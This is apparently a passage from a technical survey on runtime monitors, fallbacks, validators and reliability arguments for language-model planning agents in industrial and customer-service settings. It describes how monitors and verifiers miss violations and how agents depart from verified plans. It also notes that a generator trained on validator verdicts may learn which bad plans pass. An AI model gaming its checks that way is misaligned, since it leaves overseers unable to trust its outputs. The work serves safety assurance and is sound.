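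If reviewer fatigue is real, sending a reviewer more plans can make the system less safe. Suppose a generator writes 100 plans a day, five of them bad, and four of those are among the 20 lowest-scoring plans. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and misses 5% of bad plans lets through 0.2 bad plans a day on average. The fifth bad plan goes unreviewed, so 1.2 a day reach the crews. If reviewing all 100 raised the miss rate to 30%, 1.5 a day would reach them. These miss rates are invented, and a site would have to measure its own.

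*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in long chains, and similarly recommends placing approvals according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also proposes relaxing these approvals as a system proves reliable, which is safe only if random checks continue.

A site can test its reviewers much as it tests a validator, by adding known-bad plans to the normal queue and blocking the execution of any they approve. If reviewers reject all 60 such plans, the site can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. Repeating the test on busy days and at the end of shifts would show how much workload affects reviewers at that site.

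## Monitors and fallbacks during execution

Suppose the crew follows a plan that the validator accepted: stop the pump, close both valves and drain the pump. The inlet valve's position sensor reads "closed" because the stem has turned all the way, but the valve seat is worn and liquid still seeps through. The domain model assumes that closing a valve always stops the flow, so the plan was valid under that model. A monitor that only compares the position sensor with the plan would also miss the leak. To catch it, the monitor needs another measurement, such as the liquid level in the casing or the flow from the drain after the pump should be empty.

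Here an action did not have the effect specified in the model. A plan can also fail because the world changes after the check, for example when another team restarts a pump upstream. If the generator chooses one action at a time, the later actions don't exist yet when the first one passes the check. Dantas and colleagues point out that a monitor checking each action before execution cannot assess later ones, so a series of permitted actions can lead to a state with no permitted way out. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues for monitoring more generally because it checks what actually happens, whereas proofs made in advance depend on complete models and fixed assumptions.

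### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the *Simplex architecture*, which let engineers try new control software on a running system without having to trust it. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller with lower performance stands by. A switch monitors the system and transfers control to the simple controller when necessary. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example, because its flight computers keep control laws from the older 747 in reserve. In a planning system, the generator corresponds to the complex controller and the fallback to the simple one.

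The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Let $\text{Reach}(x,u,\Delta)$ be every state the system might pass through before the next check, a time $\Delta$ later, if it carries out command $u$ from state $x$. This set has to allow for disturbances and sensor error. The switch lets the command through only if

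$$\text{Reach}(x,u,\Delta) \subseteq R,$$

and otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the system starts in $R$, it is then still in $R$ whenever the switch acts, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

Suppose the casing is open and can hold 20 litres before it spills onto the fitters. The engineers allow for a leak of up to 2 litres a minute. In the fallback, the fitters step away while a valve further upstream closes, which takes four minutes. The monitor reads the level once a minute, with an error of up to 1 litre. It has to act as soon as the reading passes

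$$20 - 2 \times (4 + 1) - 1 = 9 \text{ litres}.$$

An alarm set at 19 litres would work as designed but go off too late. If the leak could reach 4 litres a minute, no setting would give enough warning, and the crew shouldn't open the casing with this monitor as their only protection.

The guarantee depends on correctly specifying $R$, the set of situations the system can still recover from. Engineers can calculate $R$ from the physics for a tank or an aircraft, but airline bookings have no equivalent equations, so people have to identify those situations themselves.

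### Switches, filters and gates

A *switch* hands control to the fallback. A *filter* leaves the generator in control but alters its command, and a *gate* rejects the command and waits for another. Suppose the generator commands the drain valve to open fully, which would overwhelm the site's drain. A switch hands control to the fallback, which keeps the valve shut and calls a technician. A filter opens the valve partway, and a gate leaves it shut until the generator proposes a better command.

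When commands are quantities, a filter can choose the permitted command closest to the one it received:

$$u' = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v - u \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Reach}(x,v,\Delta) \subseteq R.$$

Most commands a language model issues, such as "open the casing", have no slightly safer version. Agent-C, a system that Dantas and colleagues describe, gets a similar result by restricting the text the model can write, so that it produces a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rate of following the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. A filter creates a new problem for a plan written in advance, because the validator did not check the altered action, and later steps may depend on the original.

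*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing gates and other responses. Each rule specifies an event, the conditions to test and what to do if they hold. For example, before a household robot pours a liquid, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. Other rules prompt the user, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

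These checks take very little time. Testing a rule's conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for household robots, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds. With the rules, the robots carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without the rules. Their completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

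The researchers had written those rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules worked as intended. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught 71% of the unsafe cases. One of o1's rules banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

### Predicting a violation

A rule that fires just before a violation may leave too little time for the fallback. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of a violation further in advance. It describes the situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination leads to another in recorded runs. These counts produce a *Markov chain*, a map of states with a probability for each move between them. In one model, the robot turned on the stove in 31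 of the 184 moves recorded from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", so that move has a probability of about 17%.

During execution, the model checker PRISM uses the chain to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. The household tests used GPT-4o-mini:

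| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level. Dantas and colleagues, among others, quote 80.4% as the completion rate, but the robot completed only 47.74% of its tasks. Warnings led to half as many unsafe runs as stopping at a threshold of 0.3, with almost the same task completion. One run in seven was still unsafe because the same language model decided how to respond to each warning.

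In simulated driving, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In one collision scenario, the same threshold gave only 0.34 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly five metres. A threshold of 0.7 extended the warning to almost 24 seconds but raised an alarm in every safe test scenario. Whether 0.34 seconds is enough to meet the Simplex condition depends on the fallback.

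The calculation normally took less than 50 milliseconds for the household robot, because the monitor looked up stored results, and about 100 milliseconds for the car. ProbGuard also derives how many recorded runs would guarantee an accurate model. The robot would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task, but the experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors tested. The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the facts it tracks. A chain for the pump that tracked valve positions but not liquid levels would predict nothing about the worn valve.

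Ferrando suggests that language models could help monitors by predicting likely next events. The monitor would fall back to ordinary checks whenever a prediction is unreliable. Ferrando also warns that a language model may answer too slowly for driving or surgery.

### Soteria: a proof first, then a monitor

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof made before execution with a monitor that runs during it. The system handles requests that need a series of *tool calls*, in which the language model uses other software for tasks such as looking up or cancelling a booking.

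The language model writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, which is a flowchart with a condition, or guard, on each branch. For example, one plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, cancels if it was within 24 hours and declines otherwise. The plan omits the airline's required check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, so Soteria rejects it before any tool runs and returns the violated rule to the model. The model can retry up to eight times.

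Guards would also be useful for the pump. A plan could specify monitoring the level for five minutes after draining, then opening the casing if the level stays at zero, or leaving the casing shut and calling a technician if it doesn't. A plain list of actions cannot represent the second branch.

Each tool $a$ has a contract consisting of a precondition $P_a$ on its inputs and a postcondition $Q_a$ on its result. For each point $s$ in the flowchart, Soteria builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything that could be true there. Every tool call adds its postcondition to the formula, and every guard adds its condition. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove the following:

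- $\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a$: whenever guard $g$ allows a call to tool $a$, the tool's precondition holds.
- $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$: at least one branch is always open, so the plan can't get stuck.
- Every path through the plan obeys every policy rule.

A language model drafted the contracts and the policy rules, and the researchers checked them clause by clause, which took a few hours for each of three domains. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

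The monitor is still needed after the proof. If no plan passes within the retry limit, Soteria normally runs the best partly verified one, and the model carrying out a plan may depart from it. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and checks the rules again. If it blocks the call, the model receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. For high-stakes work, a stricter mode runs only fully verified plans and permits only the plan's next steps.

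He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models and found no violations. They compared the monitor with three others, including AgentSpec, and with no monitor. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Files and documents, best alternative | Files and documents, Soteria |
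|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than the completion figures, because the researchers counted violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces. Some of the gains are also uncertain. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference too small to show which is better. Soteria also cost about two to seven times as much per airline task as using no monitor.

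The monitor provided most of the protection. On the airline tasks, unverified plans led to 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini. Verified plans built from reusable parts still led to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans had passed verification, so its 12 violations without the monitor probably occurred mainly because the model departed from those plans.

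Soteria's proofs assume that tools behave as their contracts describe. The system checks each result against the postcondition and aborts on a mismatch, but by then the action has happened. It would also miss the worn valve, because the "close inlet" tool would return "closed", as its contract requires, while liquid continued to flow.

### The verifier tax

Blocking forbidden actions doesn't by itself get the task done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. They calculated the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks completed both correctly and without a violation:

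$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,(1 - v_i),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if task $i$ ended correctly and $v_i$ is 1 if the run broke a safety rule at any point. A single violation therefore rules out a task, even if the customer got the right result.

The study used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the version shown here, a planner, an actor and a verifier with the policy rules worked together, with the same language model in all three roles:

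| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings and peaked at 5.3%, with a verifier without the policy rules. Verification also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

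The safe success rate was already near zero without a verifier, and enforcement didn't raise it. The table therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made in papers that cite the study, that enforcement lowers the rate. The agents seldom found a permitted way to finish after a refusal, and many violations got past the verifier. The interception rate is also measured per action, not per run. If a run contains ten forbidden proposals and the verifier independently has a 94% chance of catching each one, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through.

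The verifier was a language model, and the system carried out the third consecutive proposal even if the verifier had rejected it. A high-stakes system should never carry out a rejected proposal, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, so it explains little of the result. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing some of the verifier's judgement with fixed software checks.

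Dantas and colleagues searched through the end of August 2026 and found no independent replication of the finding, whose certainty they rate as very low. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the finding depends heavily on the models and the rules. On a newer version of the airline tasks, their four models completed 28% to 52% without a violation, even with no monitor. This doesn't refute the earlier study, because the benchmark and the rules differ, but rates as low as that study's are evidently not inevitable. Soteria's higher rates also suggest that an agent does better after a refusal when it has a verified plan to return to.

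### What a fallback needs

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it is sometimes dangerous. In one of the traffic violations in the AgentSpec tests, a car had stopped in the fast lane behind an obstacle. A rule written by o1 made the car brake suddenly for anything within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances. In an example from the ProbGuard paper, a household robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. If a monitor stops that robot in the hallway, the stove stays on. Similarly, in office work, if a monitor stops an airline's agent after it cancels a booking but before it issues the refund, the customer has neither a seat nor the money.

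The right fallback for the pump depends on how far the crew has got:

| Last step completed | Danger if everything just stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| stop pump | the equipment it was cooling overheats | start the standby pump |
| close inlet and outlet | trapped liquid warms, expands and raises the pressure | open a relief line |
| drain | a leaking inlet keeps filling the drain tank | leave the casing shut and close a valve upstream |
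| open casing | the casing fills and spills | move the fitters away and close a valve upstream |

Before execution, a validator can check that each of these fallbacks exists. In the Simplex notation, every state $s_i$ that the plan passes through should lie in $R$. If a state doesn't, the engineers can change the plan, add equipment or have a person confirm the preceding step.

The fallback also has to work when other parts of the system fail. A fallback that relies on the inlet valve won't help if that valve is leaking, and one that relies on the same position sensor may never start. It can be worth asking the language model for a better plan first, but the model is the unverified part of the system, so the final fallback can't depend on it.

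If the fallback calls a technician who needs 40 minutes to arrive, it has to keep the plant safe for at least that long without further decisions. With a leak of 2 litres a minute, 80 litres would collect in the drain tank by then, so a tank with room for only 50 would overflow unless the upstream valve had closed. Engineers can test the fallback by starting it after each step of the plan, with the leak present.

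## From component error rates to the failure probability of the system

An operator deciding whether to run such a system needs to know how often it will carry out a harmful plan. The operator can't calculate this from the parts' error rates alone, because several parts can fail on the same request.

### Missed violations and gaps in the rules

A harmful plan can reach the crew because the checker misses a broken rule, or because no rule forbids what the plan does. Let $q$ be the chance that the generator's plan breaks an encoded rule, $\alpha$ the checker's false-acceptance rate for such plans, and $h$ the share of rule-abiding plans that are harmful anyway. If the generator gets one attempt and the checker accepts every plan that obeys the rules, then

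$$P(\text{harmful plan executed}) = q\alpha + (1-q)h.$$

This overstates the risk slightly, since it counts every broken rule as harmful.

Suppose 10% of plans break a rule, and one rule-abiding plan in 1,000 is harmful because of something like the missing bypass. For a company that isolates 5,000 pumps a year, these invented figures give:

| Checker | Harmful plans a year from missed violations | Harmful plans a year from gaps in the rules | Total |
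|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 4.5 | 504.5 |
| judge, α = 5% | 25 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| judge, α = 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| sound validator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With a sound validator, all remaining harm comes from gaps in the rules. If retries replace every rejected plan with one that passes, the last total rises to five, because the company carries out 5,000 rule-abiding plans. Cutting the generator's rule-breaking rate from 10% to 1% would leave that total at five, but closing half of the gaps would halve it. A better generator helps only if it avoids hazards the rules don't cover. The DESPITE robot tests suggest that this is hard even for the strongest planners.

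A monitor reduces only the harms it can detect. If it checks the same rules as the validator, it will miss the bypass too, and the company will still have five harmful plans a year. A level sensor that detects liquid in the casing nine times out of ten would cut that to 0.5 a year, if liquid in the casing is the danger in every case.

### Why two error rates don't simply multiply

Adding a second fallible checker reduces the miss rate to the product of the two checkers' rates only if a bad plan that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other bad plan to get past the other. If that condition holds and each checker misses 5% of bad plans, both miss only 0.25%.

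Suppose instead that a tenth of bad plans have subtle faults, and that each checker misses half of those and catches everything else. Each still misses 5% overall. Even if the checkers work separately, both miss a quarter of the subtle plans, which is 2.5% of all bad plans and ten times the product. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

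$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two components' chances of failing on a particular case, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their averages over all cases. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. In the example it is 0.0225, nine times the product $p_A p_B$.

The covariance can also be negative. If one checker missed half of the plans with timing faults and the other missed half of those with valve faults, no plan with only one fault would get past both. When checkers have different weaknesses like these, the probability that both miss a faulty plan is lower than the product of their separate error rates. But the operator can't quantify this benefit without knowing the covariance, which Littlewood and Rushby say is typically unknown and hard to estimate.

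### Programs written separately that fail together

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Its reliability was calculated on the assumption that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

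Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared every result with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

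Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If the programs failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail on about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities failed together, so similar teaching doesn't explain this. Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than to the specification.

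They tested only one small program, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. Some researchers disputed the experiment, but *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reports that experiments by others reached the same conclusion.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models, three programming languages and the original specification, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

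Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, though, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average program. An operator who combined three AI checkers could end up with either kind of group and couldn't tell which from the average.

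### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One uses about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a probability of failure on demand of at most one in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe its design has no faults.

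They call a channel *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, it shuts down the reactor whenever necessary. The system can therefore fail only when the complex channel fails *and* the simple channel is imperfect.
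2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does. The chance of system failure is then at most $P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect})$.
3. This equals $P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is imperfect}) \times p_B$.
4. Knowing that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this demand, so the first factor is just $p_A$.

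The result is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq p_A\,p_B.$$

Step 4 is valid because imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel, so a difficult demand doesn't affect it, even though it makes the complex channel more likely to fail. When both channels are merely reliable, a difficult demand raises both failure probabilities, and the covariance is no longer zero.

In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

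$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B.$$

With $C$ at one in 100,000, $p_A$ at one in 1,000 and $p_B$ at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 reduces their product to one in 100 million, but the bound only falls to just above one in 100,000 because $C$ is unchanged.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives rules for handling this uncertainty, one of which Littlewood and Rushby describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, even if the two beliefs are related.

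### When the complex channel is a language model that retries

A planning system executes a rule-breaking plan only if the generator writes one and the validator accepts it. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for a complex controller with a simple monitor. The generator corresponds to the controller and the validator to the monitor, but retries complicate applying the bound to a planning system.

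$p_A$ has to cover every attempt because, under the pessimistic assumption in step 2, an imperfect validator accepts the first bad plan it sees. The generator therefore fails if any attempt before a release breaks a rule. When a repair is impossible, every plan breaks a rule, so $p_A$ is 1.

Feedback also undermines step 4. Suppose a bug makes a validator reject the correct sequence for one type of pump. The generator receives a fault report and revises the sequence until the validator accepts it, but the accepted sequence may be dangerous. The validator's flaw thus makes the generator more likely to submit a bad plan. Training a generator on the validator's verdicts can create the same dependence, since the generator may learn which bad plans pass.

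A weaker bound survives all of this, because a perfect validator lets no rule-breaking plan through, whatever the generator does:

$$P(\text{rule-breaking plan executed}) \leq p_B.$$

Dropping the factor $p_A$ weakens the bound only a little when the generator is unreliable. If 10% of plans break a rule and $p_B$ is one in 100, the bound rises from one in 1,000 to a safer one in 100. Here $p_B$ is the probability that this particular validator has a flaw. A validator without a flaw will never accept a rule-breaking plan, but a flawed one may accept many in the same year.

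The bound is useful only if the checker could plausibly be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $p_B$ between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel with strong evidence, such as a machine-checked proof. The validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved correct is a good candidate for such a value. VAL was never perfect, because it had a bug involving object names. A language-model judge is known to be fallible, so its $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

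The value of $p_B$ also depends on how a perfect validator is defined. If it must stop all harm, a validator with no information about the bypass is certainly imperfect, because it will accept a harmful plan. If it only has to enforce the encoded rules, $p_B$ can be small, but $C$ must then include the gaps in those rules. $C$ must also include mistakes in translating the supervisor's request, because the generator and the validator both work from the translation.

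Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which a component worked as specified and still did harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

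### How much testing can show

An operator could avoid some of these assumptions by testing the whole system. As with the 48 Blocksworld problems, a system with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls to 5% at about $n = 3/p$, so about $3/p$ trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 5,000 pumps a year |
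|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 600 years |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for one in 10,000 from 30,000 trials to about 47,000.

A computer can generate and check 30,000 plans far faster than a crew can carry them out. But the test requests have to resemble real ones, and the test needs a correct judgment of whether each plan is harmful. If that judgment comes from the validator, the test can't reveal the validator's mistakes or gaps in its rules. An engineer has to compare the rules with the actual pipework to measure those gaps. If the engineer inspected 300 randomly chosen pumps and found no gaps, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pumps have a gap that such an inspection can find.

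Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the most critical aircraft software with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also showed that no feasible amount of testing can establish independence at these levels. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that three such versions failed independently would calculate a system failure rate of three in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low.

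Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit another way. For an observer with no other knowledge, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing has a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for a further time $t$ without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%.

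Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing for nearly 12 times as long raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

### Why an update weakens old results

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one that goes into service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure.

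The problem is worse for a language model, because an update can change its behaviour on any request, and no engineer can inspect the change line by line. If the provider updates the model twice a year, the pump company carries out only 2,500 plans with each version. Even if none of them fails, those plans rule out only failure rates above about one in 830. The update doesn't change the validator's code, so evidence about the validator still applies. This is a strong practical reason to base the safety argument on the validator.

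The record of earlier versions is some evidence about a new one. If $n$ earlier versions all met the target, and each version is an independent trial of the same development process, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five such versions, the chance is 86%. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

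Changed conditions have a similar effect, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. If the company buys a second plant with different pipework, the value of $h$ from the first plant does not apply to the second.

### What conservative Bayesian methods add

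Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a proof about the code or its record elsewhere. The usual method needs a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests, and few experts can justify that much detail. When the tests show no failures, small differences in the prior can have a large effect on the conclusion.

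*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000". The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines an early version of this problem, in which an expert has limited confidence in a claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an exact solution for any number of such beliefs.

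Applied to an assessor who believes that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, their result for failure-free tests gives these worst-case chances that the next plan fails:

| Failure-free tests | Assessor 90% sure beforehand | Assessor 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 300 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 970 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 9,200 |

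The first few hundred tests improve the result most, because they make very high failure rates implausible. More tests can't push the result below one in 10,000, because the assessor claimed only "at most one in 10,000", so the worst prior puts the whole 90% of the probability at exactly that rate. It puts the other 10% at a higher rate that still gives the system a fair chance of passing the tests.

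A well-founded belief that a component is reliable, combined with 300 tests, can support a claim that would otherwise take many thousands of tests. A proof of correctness can justify 90% confidence in a validator, but it is hard to see what could justify the same confidence in a newly updated language model. An assessor who bases that confidence only on hope will still get a reassuring number.

The table also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Tests of a planning system can easily be correlated. For example, if engineers produce 3,000 test requests by inserting different pump numbers into 30 standard sentences, the generator may treat all 100 versions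 of a sentence alike. The 3,000 tests could then provide little more evidence than 30 tests would.

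## Building the assurance case

Tests alone can't show that the pump company's system is safe enough, because the company would need far too many of them. Its engineers also have proofs, inspections and records, and they have to explain how all the evidence together justifies letting the system run. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that other people can look for flaws in it. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*.

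The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Other British industries followed, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Under this approach, a regulator sets goals and the operator argues that its design meets them.

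There is little solid evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues report that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible, and that a case can become a paperwork exercise, a risk that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted. Trust in a system should therefore depend on whether the claims in its safety case survive serious attempts to prove them wrong, not on how long or well presented the case is.

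### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the validator never accepts a plan that breaks a site rule". *Evidence* is something concrete, such as a proof or a test result. An *argument* is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place.

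The most common way to draw an assurance case is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), described in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Rectangles hold claims, called goals, parallelograms hold arguments, called strategies, and circles hold evidence, called solutions. A solid-headed arrow points from a claim to its support, and a hollow-headed arrow points to context, such as the software version the claim applies to. A hollow diamond under a claim means its support is unfinished.

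A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, as when somebody finds a dangerous plan that the validator accepted. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, engineers might inspect 3,000 jobs and find no gaps in the rules. If all those jobs were in the newer half of the plant, the inspections don't show that the rules are complete for the whole plant, although they may be.

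Reviewers have to find the defeaters, which can be hard in a large case. A case for an air traffic control system can run to over 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who must first work out what the argument is may comment mostly on presentation. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to be useful, so people still had to refine the reviews. Newer models would probably do better.

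### Arguing about the model or about the system

The company can argue either that the language model is trustworthy, because its training and tests show that it proposes safe plans, or that the system is safe whatever the model proposes. This choice determines which evidence the company needs and how much of it remains valid after a model update.

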